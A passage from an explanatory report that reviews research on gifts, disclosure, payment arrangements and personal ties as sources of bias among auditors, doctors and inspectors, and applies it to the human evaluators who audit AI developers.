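When decision makers bought for themselves, the loss reduced their own payoff, which has a weight of 1 instead of *α*. The condition becomes *k* > 1 + *Δ*/(16*α*). If *α* is a quarter, *k* must exceed 2.5. This fits the working paper's finding that fewer than 5% chose the giver's much worse product for themselves. An evaluator is in the position of someone buying for others, because most of the harm from a lenient report falls on other people.

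The formula also suggests a limit, since *k* would have to exceed 11 if the client stood to lose 160 tokens. An evaluator with these preferences would clear a model they knew to be dangerous only if they were extraordinarily attached to the developer, but very little attachment would be enough for them to soften a sentence about a minor flaw.

### Disclosure and bigger gifts

Malmendier and Schmidt also let clients see whether the decision maker had received a gift and which product the decision maker chose. Decision makers still chose the giver's product 65% of the time. In the larger sample, disclosure lowered that share by 6.6 percentage points, which could easily be chance. For the much worse products, the share fell by 20 points. Chance alone would produce a fall that large about 6 times in 100, slightly above the usual cutoff of 5.

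The published article says disclosure "may be ineffective", which is fairer than the working paper abstract's "not effective". Disclosure might restrain blatant favouritism without affecting close calls, where an evaluator has the most discretion. Letting clients punish the decision maker, in addition to disclosure, made no clear difference.

Tripling the gift weakened its effect. Decision makers chose the giver's product 50% of the time after a large gift and 68% after a small one. Malmendier and Schmidt suggest that because producers gave the large gift 92% of the time, recipients expected it and felt less grateful. They also mention that a large gift may make the motive too obvious.

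The result is evidence that a low price doesn't make a gift harmless. It doesn't show that a $500 dinner influences people less than a coffee does, because the "large" gift was worth only about 20 cents and the difference between the two gift sizes was only weakly significant.

In another version of the experiment, clients could offer the decision maker 10% of their profits. When they did, the gift no longer affected how often decision makers chose the much worse product in the working paper, but this result is less certain in the larger sample. When clients could have shared their profits but didn't, two-thirds of decision makers who had received a gift chose the much worse product. Paying auditors for accuracy might therefore help, but an auditor who expected a bonus and didn't get one could become more lenient.

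### Working for an interested party

Being hired by a company can bias an auditor in its favour, even without gifts. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave five difficult accounting cases to 139 professional auditors at a Big Four firm. Half read that the company had hired them as its auditor, and the others read that they were working for an outside investor. The first group approved the company's accounting 29% of the time and the second 21%, a gap that chance would produce about 4 times in 100.

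The eight-point difference is modest, and both groups rejected most of what the companies proposed. But the cases were hypothetical, and no real client would read the answers. The auditors also had reasons to be strict. They had recently come from Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, after its conviction for obstructing justice, and their consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias".

Two further experiments each used 112 paid volunteers, most of them young adults. Participants played buyers, sellers or their agents in the sale of a company that independent experts had valued at $14 million. After advising their side, the agents gave the researchers a private valuation and earned $3 if it was within $3 million of the experts' figure. In the first of the two experiments, the average valuation was $17.6 million among sellers' agents and $9.8 million among buyers' agents. The buyers'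 agents thought their role had lowered their valuation by about $130,000, but their average was $4.2 million below the experts' figure.

Moore and colleagues found no significant difference in private valuations between agents who earned a flat $9, agents who shared their client's gains and agents who hoped for future business. They had expected a larger financial interest to produce more bias. They had also expected friendship to increase bias, but agents who had chatted with their client for a few minutes about hobbies and home towns were not significantly more biased than agents who never met theirs.

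These failures make it harder to use the study to justify rules on money or friendship. Still, each experiment had only 56 agents across six conditions, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. A short chat is also a poor stand-in for the closeness that can develop over six months of lunches.

### The moral seduction argument

In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) offered a broader theory, moral seduction, to explain why auditors go easy on clients. They argue that pressures to slant a conclusion build up gradually and that most professionals don't notice. For example, an auditor might accept a slightly generous estimate one year and find it harder to reject a more generous one the next. If they are right, an auditor's sincere assurance of independence is weak evidence of it.

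It would also explain why legal penalties work less well than hoped. The auditor knows the client personally and will face its anger immediately, while the investors are strangers and prosecution is unlikely and would come much later.

In their private valuations, agents lost money through a bias they had a financial reason to correct. This counts against the standard economic view that auditors knowingly weigh their fees against the risk of getting caught, and that heavier penalties would therefore work. But a $3 bonus is a weak test, because the prospect of losing a licence might make people check their own reasoning much harder.

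The theory is that honesty is not enough to prevent bias, so the objection that most professionals are honest does not refute it. A stronger objection is that people with ties to a company often know the most about it. Some accountants used this argument to defend selling consulting services to their audit clients. Because AI has so few experts, this is a reason to tolerate some past ties, but it does not justify free dinners.

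The claim that professionals are unaware of their bias looks overstated. The Munich students knew that gifts had influenced them, and the agents in the company-sale experiment rated their own bias at 4.6 on a scale from 0 to 10, although they badly underestimated its size in dollars. If an auditor's denial of bias counted as evidence of it, the theory would be impossible to refute. Comparing the judgements of auditors with and without a tie is a fairer test. On that test, the eight-point gap among professionals is evidence of bias, but it concerns the tie of being hired rather than gifts.

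### When disclosure makes advice worse

The best-known experiment on disclosure, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore's *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), tested whether warning people about an adviser's conflict of interest protects them. Students estimated the value of the coins in six jars. The estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from a few feet away, while advisers examined it closely and suggested a figure.

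Cain's dissertation, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, reports the same experiment and puts the number of participants at 147. Estimators could earn up to $5 for accuracy in one randomly chosen round. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate, but others earned up to $5.50 when the estimator guessed too high. The researchers disclosed this conflict to some estimators and hid it from others.

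| Average result | No conflict | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion (true average $18.16) | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus adviser's own private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's pay per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure more than doubled the advisers' exaggeration. Estimators moved about $2.50 further from the advice, but the advice had risen by $4. Estimators' pay fell by about a fifth, although the drop narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

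Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, study two explanations. Advisers may exaggerate strategically because they expect the other person to discount what they say. They may also feel morally licensed to mislead someone who has had fair warning.

Readers struggle to ignore a number they have seen. Cain describes a separate experiment in which 112 students estimated figures such as the population of the United States after seeing a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. Warning students that whoever suggested the answer wanted them to get it wrong had no significant effect.

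The coin experiment was flawed because people tended to undervalue the jars, which sometimes made inflated advice closer to the truth. Cain therefore ran a second version with 261 people, using real Pittsburgh house prices and keeping the same pairs for four rounds. It replicated at least the advisers' exaggeration. Advisers without a conflict suggested about $204,500 on average, compared with $236,137 for those with a hidden conflict and $255,394 for those who had to write out a disclosure by hand.

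Researchers disagree about the overall effect of disclosure. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge experiments in which feedback, sanctions and professional norms reduced the harm, but argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose.

In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy used the coin-jar task again, this time with advisers who had reputations to protect. They conclude that mandatory disclosure can make a conflict worse, and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. The second finding applies poorly to AI auditing, because their advisers competed for the people who relied on their advice, whereas paid AI auditors compete for the developer's business.

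The advisers in the coin experiment also still stood to gain from misleading people, as an evaluator with shares in a developer would. An evaluator who has already eaten a dinner the developer paid for has no such gain ahead, so disclosing the dinner gives them no strategic reason to exaggerate. In *You Owe Me*, where the gift was also in the past, disclosure didn't make the bias worse.

### Bans, caps and disclosure for AI evaluators

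None of these experiments gave a gift to a professional auditor. The students made one-off choices alone, for small stakes, and no colleague reviewed them. AI evaluators work in teams for days or weeks and sign reports that other researchers may criticise, which could make a gift matter less. But they also meet the same developer again and hope to keep their access to its models. Malmendier and Schmidt deliberately removed such incentives, so their figures could just as easily understate the effect of gifts on AI audits as overstate it.

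A total ban on gifts has the best support. Decision makers chose what the client wanted 92% of the time when producers could not give gifts, compared with 64% when they could. Schmidt asks his students not to send him presents, and told the American Economic Association that some fields should abolish gifts. A ban would not remove the bias that comes from working for the audited company. The remedy for that bias is to change who hires and pays the auditor.

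The case for a value cap is weaker. Value caps and accountants' "trivial and inconsequential" threshold are both based on the assumption that a cheap gift has little effect, but in the Munich experiment a gift worth a few cents changed many decisions. The experiment doesn't show whether a sandwich would affect a professional with a reputation to protect. Studies of doctors who accept meals come closer to answering that question.

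Disclosure is still worth requiring, as long as it doesn't replace a stronger rule. In 2000 the SEC proposed to ban auditors from selling many consulting services to their audit clients. According to Moore and colleagues, the large accounting firms lobbied hard against the plan, and a compromise reached the year before Enron collapsed let most of the consulting continue if companies disclosed what they paid for it.

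## Studies of doctors who accept meals and of hospitals that ban gifts

Medicine has more data on small gifts than any other profession. Drug companies send sales representatives to doctors' offices, often with lunch for the staff. Since August 2013, a US law, the Physician Payments Sunshine Act, has required the companies to disclose what they give. The disclosures go into a public database, Open Payments, which holds 93.97 million searchable records, according to PALTmed's *CMS Publishes Program Year 2025 Open Payments Data* (2026). Healthcare Brew's *Pharma companies paid providers $14.7 billion in 2025* (2026) reports that drug and device companies gave medical professionals and teaching hospitals a record $14.67 billion in 2025. Most of that paid for research, but $3.92 billion was general payments, which include speaking fees, consulting fees and meals.

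The government also publishes what each doctor prescribes to patients on Medicare, its insurance programme for older people. Researchers can match the two sets of records and check whether doctors who accepted a meal from a company prescribed more of its drug. Neither set of records exists for AI evaluators.

### A lunch worth less than $20

The best-known study of this kind is DeJong, Aguilar and colleagues' *Pharmaceutical industry-sponsored meals and physician prescribing patterns for Medicare beneficiaries* (2016). It covers 279,669 doctors and four classes of drug. In each class the researchers picked the most prescribed brand-name drug and looked for doctors who had received a meal promoting it between August and December 2013. They found 63,524 payments connected with the four drugs, and 95% of these were meals, which cost less than $20 on average. At least three-quarters of the doctors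 received no such payments.

The results are odds ratios, where the odds are the chance that a prescription is for the promoted drug divided by the chance that it is for another drug in the same class. An odds ratio of 1 would mean that doctors who accepted one meal were as likely to prescribe the promoted drug as doctors who accepted none. The last column of the table, on doctors who received meals on at least four days, comes from Chemistry World's *Accepting even small meals from drug industry reps appears to influence doctors' prescription rates*.

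| Promoted drug | Used for | Share of prescriptions in its class | Odds ratio, one meal against none | Prescribing rate, meals on four or more days against none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosuvastatin (Crestor) | High cholesterol | 8.8% | 1.18 | 1.8 times |
| Nebivolol (Bystolic) | High blood pressure | 3.3% | 1.70 | 5.4 times |
| Olmesartan (Benicar) | High blood pressure | 1.6% | 1.52 | 4.5 times |
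| Desvenlafaxine (Pristiq) | Depression | 0.6% | 2.18 | 3.4 times |

The odds ratios for a single meal make the change in prescribing sound larger than it is. If a doctor prescribes desvenlafaxine 0.6% of the time, an odds ratio of 2.18 raises that to about 1.3%, a change of fewer than one prescription in a hundred. For rosuvastatin, the rate rises from 8.8% to about 10%. These changes are small, but they are linked to a gift worth only $20.

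Doctors who received meals costing more than $20 prescribed the promoted drugs at even higher rates. In the Munich experiment, by contrast, a larger gift had a weaker effect than a small one.

### Which came first, the meal or the prescription

DeJong and colleagues describe their result as an association. Sales representatives choose whom to feed, and they may prefer doctors who already like the drug. The dates make this harder to rule out. The prescriptions cover all of 2013 but the recorded meals begin in August, so many of the prescriptions came before the recorded meals, although the same doctors may well have eaten earlier meals that nobody had to report.

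The researchers adjusted for many factors, including each doctor's specialty, practice size and general preference for brand-name drugs, according to TCTMD's *When Industry Pays for Meals, Physicians Are More Likely to Prescribe Certain Brand-name Drugs*. Those adjustments don't account for a doctor's preference for one particular drug.

*Association between industry payments and prescriptions of long-acting insulin* (2021) compared 102,590 doctors, matching those who received payments connected with these insulins in 2016 to similar doctors who did not. In 2017 the paid doctors had 57.8 more insulin claims each, but the gap had widened by only about 2.4 claims since 2016, so nearly all of it already existed that year. The 57.8 figure therefore almost certainly overstates the influence of payments, though 2.4 probably understates it, since money received early in 2016 could have affected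 prescribing in the same year.

*No Free Lunch* (Grennan, Myers and colleagues, 2024) uses hospital gift rules to make a better comparison. Many teaching hospitals restrict what companies may give their doctors. A sales representative who can't provide meals to the doctors at a large hospital has less reason to visit the area, so independent doctors nearby also get fewer meals, even though the hospital's rules don't bind them. The reason they get fewer meals has nothing to do with which drugs they prefer. If that holds, any difference in their prescribing is due to the meals and whatever came with them.

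The study covered heart specialists in 2011 and 2012 and two branded statins, Lipitor and Crestor, which cost about seven times as much as generic alternatives. Accepting meals from the manufacturer raised prescribing of its statin by 34% for the average doctor, roughly as much as cutting the patient's own cost by $28. The estimate is for relationships that included at least one meal, not for the effect of a single meal. It also depends on doctors near hospitals with strict gift rules being otherwise comparable to doctors elsewhere, and Grennan and colleagues found it particularly important to compare similar local markets.

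Meals had at least about twice the average effect on the most responsive tenth of doctors, and an effect indistinguishable from zero on the least responsive tenth. A doctor who says that lunch makes no difference may be telling the truth, but companies aimed their meals at the doctors who were responsive. A developer that hosts the same few evaluators year after year could also learn which of them respond to hospitality, perhaps without trying to.

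The meals may even have benefited patients. Doctors prescribe statins less often than clinical guidelines recommend, and Grennan and colleagues estimate that the meals moved prescribing closer to the right level, though at great expense. Colleen Carey, an economist at Cornell, told KALW (2024) that cancer patients whose doctors received payments lived neither longer nor shorter lives. Bias can improve a judgement that was already wrong in the opposite direction. Dinners from developers might therefore make AI evaluators' reports more accurate if evaluators were generally too harsh, but nobody has shown that they are.

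The newest research mostly adds more studies of the same kind. *Associations between pharmaceutical industry interactions with physicians and chronic nonmalignant pain management* (2026) reviews ten studies of painkillers, nine of them based on Open Payments, and finds that payments are associated with more prescribing. PH-KSP's *Do financial conflicts of interest influence medical prescribing practices* (2026) reports that a Yale study found the same association for drugs that treat high blood pressure in the lungs, with more payments linked to more prescriptions. Sales representatives choose which doctors to target in these markets too, so agreement between many such studies is weaker evidence than it seems that payments increase prescribing.

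The evidence on travel is thinner. *Interactions between physicians and the pharmaceutical industry generally and sales representatives specifically* (2017), a systematic review, describes doctors who attended a company's symposium at a tourist destination with all expenses paid. Their prescribing of two of the company's drugs then tripled, though they insisted the trip had not affected them. The same review found no significant link between company-paid lunches or dinners and doctors' requests that a hospital stock the company's drug. Such a request is more like an audit finding than a prescription is, because it is a formal, occasional decision that colleagues scrutinise.

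### Hospitals that restricted gifts

Between 2006 and 2012, 19 teaching hospitals in five US states introduced rules on sales visits. Ian Larkin, George Loewenstein and their co-workers (2017) used 16 million prescriptions for 262 drugs to compare 2,126 of the hospitals' doctors with 24,593 similar doctors who were not subject to such rules. They measured how each group's prescribing changed and subtracted one change from the other. This largely removes the effect of trends that affect both groups, such as the arrival of a cheap generic.

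Before the rules, the average promoted drug had 19.3% of the prescriptions in its class. Afterwards, its share fell by 1.67 percentage points relative to the comparison group, or 8.7% of its earlier share. Unpromoted drugs gained 0.84 points. The comparison group's prescribing of promoted drugs declined only slightly over the same period, according to NNLM, a US network of medical libraries.

None of the hospitals excluded sales representatives completely. The most common rule was a ban on meals and other small gifts, as Larkin explains in Rea (2017), *Restricting Pharmaceutical Reps' Marketing Tactics Changes Physician Prescribing Behavior*. Larkin thinks this suggests that the gifts themselves have an influence, because the representatives could still come and talk. This is the most useful result in the medical literature for AI evaluators because it roughly tests an arrangement in which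 they keep talking to the developer's engineers but stop accepting free meals.

The study of 19 hospitals is only a rough trial of gift bans, because most of the hospitals changed several things at once. Eleven of them regulated gifts, restricted where representatives could go, and had a way to enforce the rules. Prescribing changed significantly at eight of those eleven, but at only one of the other eight, which each lacked at least one of the three measures. A gift ban that nobody enforces may therefore achieve little. The hospitals also chose their own policies, so the strictest hospitals may have employed doctors who were ready to change anyway.

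*Doctors' Conflict-of-Interest* (2026) reports that fewer than half of the clinical researchers interviewed at Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco could describe their institutions' conflict-of-interest policies. An evaluation group of 30 people should find it easier to tell everyone the rule.

### State bans, limits and disclosure laws

*Gifts and influence* (King and Bearman, 2017) compares the different rules that American states tried before the national disclosure law. It uses 189 million prescriptions from 2005 to 2009 to track four new psychiatric drugs. Two of the drugs had real advantages over older ones, and the other two had little or none. The table gives the reduction in the odds that a doctor would prescribe the drug at all in a given month, compared with states that had no rules.

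| Drug | Advantage over older drugs | Gift ban and public disclosure | Gift limits | Disclosure to the state only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vyvanse | Longer acting, harder to abuse | 48% | 34% | 25% |
| Cymbalta | Also treats some kinds of pain | 39% | 37% | 6% (could be chance) |
| Invega | Little or none | 40% | 31% | 18% |
| Pristiq | Little or none | 83% | 29% | 25% |

Bans worked better than limits, and limits better than disclosure, for all four drugs, but the word "ban" is misleading here. King and Bearman counted two states as having bans, Minnesota and Vermont, and Vermont did not ban gifts until 2009, the last year of the data. Minnesota only capped them, forbidding gifts totaling $50 or more a year from one company, which is almost the same cap that applies to US government employees. The result is therefore decent evidence for a low annual limit that counts every gift, but little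 evidence about a ban on all gifts, however small.

The "gift limits" column describes California and Nevada, which required companies to follow their own industry's code. The code allowed meals served with an educational presentation, as well as educational items worth up to $100 each, with no annual limit. Prescribing was lower even under this weak rule. But the states differed in other ways, and each column covers so few of them that some of the differences in prescribing could reflect local medical habits.

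Restricting gifts also had a downside, since doctors in states with bans were slower to adopt Vyvanse, which had real advantages. King and Bearman found that doctors in those states learned more from their colleagues when a relatively useful drug appeared, which partly made up for the lost contact with salespeople.

The disclosure laws in the last column were weak. Companies in Maine, West Virginia and Washington, D.C. reported their spending to the government, but patients could not easily look it up. Massachusetts went further in 2009 by publishing payments to named doctors in a searchable database. Chao and Larkin found in *Regulating Conflicts of Interest in Medicine Through Public Disclosure* (2022) that Massachusetts doctors prescribed fewer promoted drugs than similar doctors in other states. Prescribing of these drugs did not fall among the doctors who accepted the largest payments.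 According to UCLA Anderson Review, the researchers called these doctors "immune to disclosure" and suggested that only outright bans might remove the conflict completely.

Chao and Larkin think some doctors stopped accepting meals because they didn't want to appear on the list. If they are right, disclosure works by discouraging people from accepting gifts, and doesn't reduce the influence of the gifts they still accept. This would help reconcile the Massachusetts result with the coin-jar experiment, in which advisers could not refuse their conflict of interest and disclosure made their advice worse. However, Massachusetts also restricted some gifts that year, so disclosure may not explain the whole result.

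An AI evaluator could publish the meals, flights and hotel nights provided on each visit, along with the names of the people who received them. A named list would probably deter more people from accepting such gifts than a general statement that the team accepted "reasonable hospitality".

### What doctors believe about themselves

In Steinman and colleagues' *Of principles and pens* (2001), a survey of trainee doctors, 61% said that contact with drug companies and their promotions did not influence their own prescribing, but only 16% thought other doctors were equally unaffected. Some of the 61% may have been right, given how widely doctors varied in the statin study, but they can't all have been right if most doctors are influenced, as most of the trainees believed.

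Thirteen trainees thought it inappropriate to accept lunches at conferences and 18 thought the same about pens, but all of them had accepted the gift they considered inappropriate. More than two-thirds of the trainees nevertheless agreed that a hospital could properly make rules about contact with industry. Someone who trusts their own judgement but doubts other people's could reasonably hold that view, and AI evaluators could support a gift rule on the same grounds without admitting that gifts would influence them.

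It is also awkward for an individual doctor to refuse a meal. DeJong told TCTMD that "it's hard to turn away a drug rep you've known for 15 years" who has brought lunch for the whole office.

### From prescriptions to audit reports

A drug company's lunch comes with a sales pitch, so a doctor who accepts one may change their prescribing because of the pitch rather than the food. In UCSF's *With a Free Meal from Pharma, Doctors Are More Likely to Prescribe Brand-Name Drugs* (2016), Adams Dudley, the senior scientist on the 2016 meal study, describes these meals as opportunities for representatives to discuss their products. An AI evaluator is supposed to hear the developer's case in meetings and documents, with or without a meal, so for a gift rule only the extra influence of the food matters. The meal studies can't isolate that influence, and the studies of teaching hospitals isolate it only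 partly.

An engineer who explains over lunch why four missed attacks are nothing to worry about is also making a pitch, even if nobody planned it. Evaluators can also hear such pitches much more often than doctors do. In DeJong and colleagues' study, the doctors in the top group received meals about a drug on four or more days in five months. An evaluator who ate in the developer's canteen every day of a three-week visit would reach four days in the first week.

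Gifts from rival companies might partly cancel out in medicine, because each pushes the doctor towards a different drug. *How often do oncologists receive industry payments from competing companies* (2026) finds that a substantial minority of cancer doctors receive money from every competing manufacturer in a class, although even these "balanced" payments may be associated with different prescribing. There is less reason to expect gifts to cancel out in auditing, because every developer would like a lenient report. Meals from all of them would push an evaluator towards leniency, except perhaps when the evaluator is ranking one developer against another.

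Other differences suggest that the effect would be smaller in AI audits. A doctor usually chooses a drug alone and in a few minutes, often between two that work equally well, whereas evaluators work in teams. The medical studies are strong enough to show that a $20 lunch can influence a trained professional, but the 34% and 8.7% figures do not estimate any effect in AI audits.

Nobody could currently produce such estimates for AI evaluators. Doctors write huge numbers of prescriptions, and researchers can often compare the drug prescribed with a cheap generic. An evaluator may sign only a few reports a year, each on a different model, and there is no record of what the same person would have written without the dinners. Even with 16 million prescriptions, Larkin and colleagues found a significant change at only nine of 19 hospitals.

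Evaluators could start collecting comparable data. Colleagues who had never visited the developer could rate the severity of each finding before seeing the visiting team's rating, and researchers could track the difference between the two ratings over many audits. A gap would not prove that the meals had influenced the visitors, since the visitors would also know the developer's systems better. Researchers could learn more by comparing the gap on visits where the developer paid for the meals with the gap on visits where the evaluators paid for their own.

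## Studies of working auditors, their paymasters and their relationships

A second team that has no contact with the developer could check an AI evaluator's findings. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tried something similar with pollution audits in Gujarat, India, for *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They had independent teams repeat auditors' measurements at industrial plants. They also ran a randomized experiment on auditors doing their ordinary jobs, changing who chose and paid them at half of the plants.

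### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required many highly polluting plants to commission an annual audit. The plant hires and pays a private audit firm, which visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in the air and wastewater, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. The scheme had safeguards on paper. Auditors needed technical degrees and recertification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off a firm that filed inaccurate reports.

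Judging by the prices, the safeguards weren't working. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, and people in the business said a report could cost as little as 10,000 (about $200). Doing the work properly at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, would have cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities. For two years, 233 used a new system and the other 240 kept the old one. Under the new system, the researchers randomly assigned each plant an auditor, whom it had to accept. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay depended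 on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also checked plants in the old system, whose auditors did not know that these checks might happen. The table gives the results for airborne particles.

| Share of particle readings just below the legal limit (75% to 100% of it) | Old system | New system |
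|---|---|---|
| Auditors' reports | 73% | 39% |
| Independent checks | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the particle limit, but the independent checks showed that 59% did. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more violations at the plants that weren't paying them. The improvement therefore didn't come from recruiting more honest firms.

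About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, although a few extremely dirty plants in the old system account for part of that gap. The dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions, probably because they faced the greatest risk of severe penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was just above the limit. An accurate AI audit might change less if nobody outside the company can act on it. Under the White House accord, the auditor reports to a committee of the developer's own board.

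### Which reform worked

Duflo and colleagues introduced the reforms as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Two findings offer some evidence, though neither comes from a randomised comparison. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, just when accuracy began to affect pay. Firms that had recently had a check at an old-system plant also began reporting more accurately at such plants.

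Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. If a pool pays the auditor but the plant still chooses, the plant can shop for a lenient one. Without checks, an auditor can take a higher fee and keep inventing numbers. With checks alone, auditors who wanted to be rehired would still benefit from a reputation for leniency. Paying AI auditors from a common pool would therefore leave much of the problem in place if developers still picked their own auditors. Duflo and colleagues also suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where it takes time to learn a client's affairs, as it would at an AI developer.

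None of the reforms restricted gifts, so the experiment can't show whether a gift rule would have helped, or whether one would be unnecessary once the plant no longer paid the auditor. The misconduct in Gujarat was also much cruder than the bias that gift rules are meant to prevent. Auditors there made up readings, while an evaluator who had accepted the developer's hospitality would be more likely to soften a judgement than invent a result.

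### Audits of factory working conditions

Clothing, toy and electronics brands use auditors to check whether their suppliers follow rules on child labour, wages, working hours and safety. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) analysed 16,795 of these audits, which one large auditing company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. The auditors recorded an average of 6.5 violations per audit.

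The researchers compared different audits of the same factory, adjusting for factors such as the year, the size of the team and the number of previous audits. Factories tend to fix problems between visits, so without the last adjustment, returning auditors would look lenient.

| Feature of the audit | Compared with | Difference in violations recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Someone on the team had audited the factory before | An entirely new team | 0.3 fewer (4%) |
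| The factory or its agent paid | The brand paid | 0.6 fewer (8%) |
| All-female team | All-male team | 0.35 more |
| Mixed team | All-male team | Nearly 0.5 more |
| Best-trained member had taken one more course | One course fewer | 0.14 more |

The link with payment was twice as large as the link with a returning auditor. The brands nearly always decided who would pay, so factories with more to hide probably did not volunteer to pay for their own audits. But this was not an experiment, so some unmeasured difference between the audits could explain part of either result.

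Returning auditors may have gone easier on managers they knew. They may also have rechecked the problems they remembered and missed new ones, which would be a failure of attention rather than of independence. Short and colleagues can't tell these explanations apart. Nobody re-inspected the factories to check the audits, as colleges did in Gujarat, so the returning auditors' lower counts may even have been more accurate, with newcomers recording trivial faults.

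Training had a larger effect than not sending auditors back to the same factory. A team whose best-trained member had taken nine courses recorded about one more violation than a team whose best-trained member had taken two. The courses taught skills such as spotting manipulated payrolls, so this is not evidence that ethics training would protect auditors from the influence of hospitality. Teams that included women may have found more violations because many of the factories' workers were women, and auditors said these workers spoke more openly to other women. That explanation might not apply at an AI developer.

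Managers of several auditing companies told the researchers that sending the same auditor back can make an audit faster and cheaper. For a small AI evaluator, that saving could easily outweigh a 4% difference in findings, if the difference were no larger than in these factories.

### Auditors and clients from the same university

Friendship is difficult to measure, so researchers studying Chinese companies have used attendance at the same university as a proxy. In China individual auditors sign the audit report, and their education is on record. He, Pittman and colleagues (2017), in *Do Social Ties between External Auditors and Audit Committee Members Affect Audit Quality?*, looked for auditors who had attended the same university as someone on the client's audit committee, the board members who oversee the audit.

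The working-paper version of He and colleagues' study covers 6,998 annual audits from 2004 to 2010. Auditors who had attended the same university as a member of the company's audit committee were about 33% less likely to issue a modified opinion, which warns readers about a problem or uncertainty in the accounts. The link was generally stronger when the two had studied in the same department, or when the member chaired the committee or had an accounting background. Many of these pairs had probably never met as students, so friendship might have a larger effect.

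Guan, Su and colleagues (2016) reached a similar conclusion about auditors and executives in *Do school ties between auditors and client executives influence audit outcomes?* CUHK Business School's *Guanxi and Auditing* (guanxi is Chinese for personal connections) discusses both studies. It reports that auditors with ties to executives gave more favourable opinions, even to companies in financial distress. Connected auditors also earned higher fees, perhaps because the executives were returning a favour. The effects were weaker when the audit firm was large or based far from the client.

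The two studies are not fully independent of each other, because they share a co-author, Wu Donghui, and both concern Chinese companies. A different team, Wang, Chen and Zhang (2025), has since found something similar in data from 2009 to 2019. Their paper, *Do alumni relationships between executive directors and auditors matter for financial reporting quality?*, links such ties to more earnings management, which means using accounting choices to make profits look better or smoother.

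AI evaluators will often share a university or a former employer with the people they assess, and the field is too small to exclude everyone with such a tie. An evaluation group could still avoid putting someone in charge of assessing a team led by a close friend.

### Telling knowledge from leniency

A personal tie can also improve an audit. A committee member who trusts the auditor may share more information, or side with the auditor when management resists a correction. If the company then fixed its accounts before publishing them, the auditor would have no reason to issue a warning, so fewer warnings would reflect good work.

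To find out which was happening, He and colleagues looked for later restatements, in which a company corrects figures it has already published, and for regulators' penalties over false accounts. Connected auditors' clients had more of both than other companies, which indicates that the auditors missed or excused real problems. If the rates had been no higher, any missing warnings would probably have been unnecessary. Investors also valued the connected auditors' clients less.

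This method can show that an audit was worse, but not why, because an auditor who knowingly protects a friend would leave the same record as one who believes the friend's explanation. The method also misses errors that nobody discovers. In AI, researchers could check whether serious faults later emerged in systems that evaluators had approved, though a developer might replace the system before anyone found them.

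Some evidence favours familiarity. Ties between auditors and chief executives were associated with more reliable accounting, as well as higher fees, in a Korean study cited by He and colleagues. They also describe conflicting research on companies that hire people from their audit firms. Some studies found that this damaged audits, while others found no threat to independence or even better audits. Because the effect on audit quality is uncertain, the case for a cooling-off period before such moves depends partly on how they look to outsiders.

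### Changing the partner

Researchers can also study familiarity through the rotation of audit partners, which American law requires at listed companies. *Does mandatory rotation of audit partners improve audit quality?* (2014) used unusual Chinese data on audit adjustments, the corrections auditors require before a company publishes its accounts. According to CUHK Business School, the study covered 6,341 annual audits from 2006 to 2010. Adjustments were more frequent in a departing partner's last year and in the new partner's first.

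The increase in the new partner's first year fits the usual argument that a newcomer notices more. The increase in the old partner's last year is more revealing, because that partner's knowledge of the client and relationship with it had hardly changed in a year. The difference was that a colleague would soon take over and see the work. Professor Zhang, one of the researchers, thinks departing partners wanted to clean up the accounts before the handover.

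ACCA (2018), a professional body for accountants, reports that new partners did not reverse the corrections their predecessors had made in the final year. This is evidence against the objection that partners simply disagree about accounting, and that each change of partner therefore produces corrections without improving anything. An AI evaluator might get some of the benefit of rotation without rotating anyone, by telling the lead tester at the start that a colleague will repeat part of the work.

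American data give rotation much less support. *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, by Gipper, Hail and Leuz, found no evidence that audit quality declined on average as a partner's tenure lengthened, and little sign that a new partner's fresh look improved it. The sample covered 3,300 clients of the six biggest audit firms and 2,385 mandatory rotations between 2008 and 2014, according to CPA Practice Advisor (2020).

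The two countries may differ because American regulators enforce the rules more strictly, which would leave less leniency for a new partner to correct. American lead partners also have to leave a client after five years, so the American data don't cover 15-year relationships. Audit firms in Gujarat could work with the same plant for only three years, and their audits were still full of false readings. Rotation evidently can't make up for a payment system that rewards false reports.

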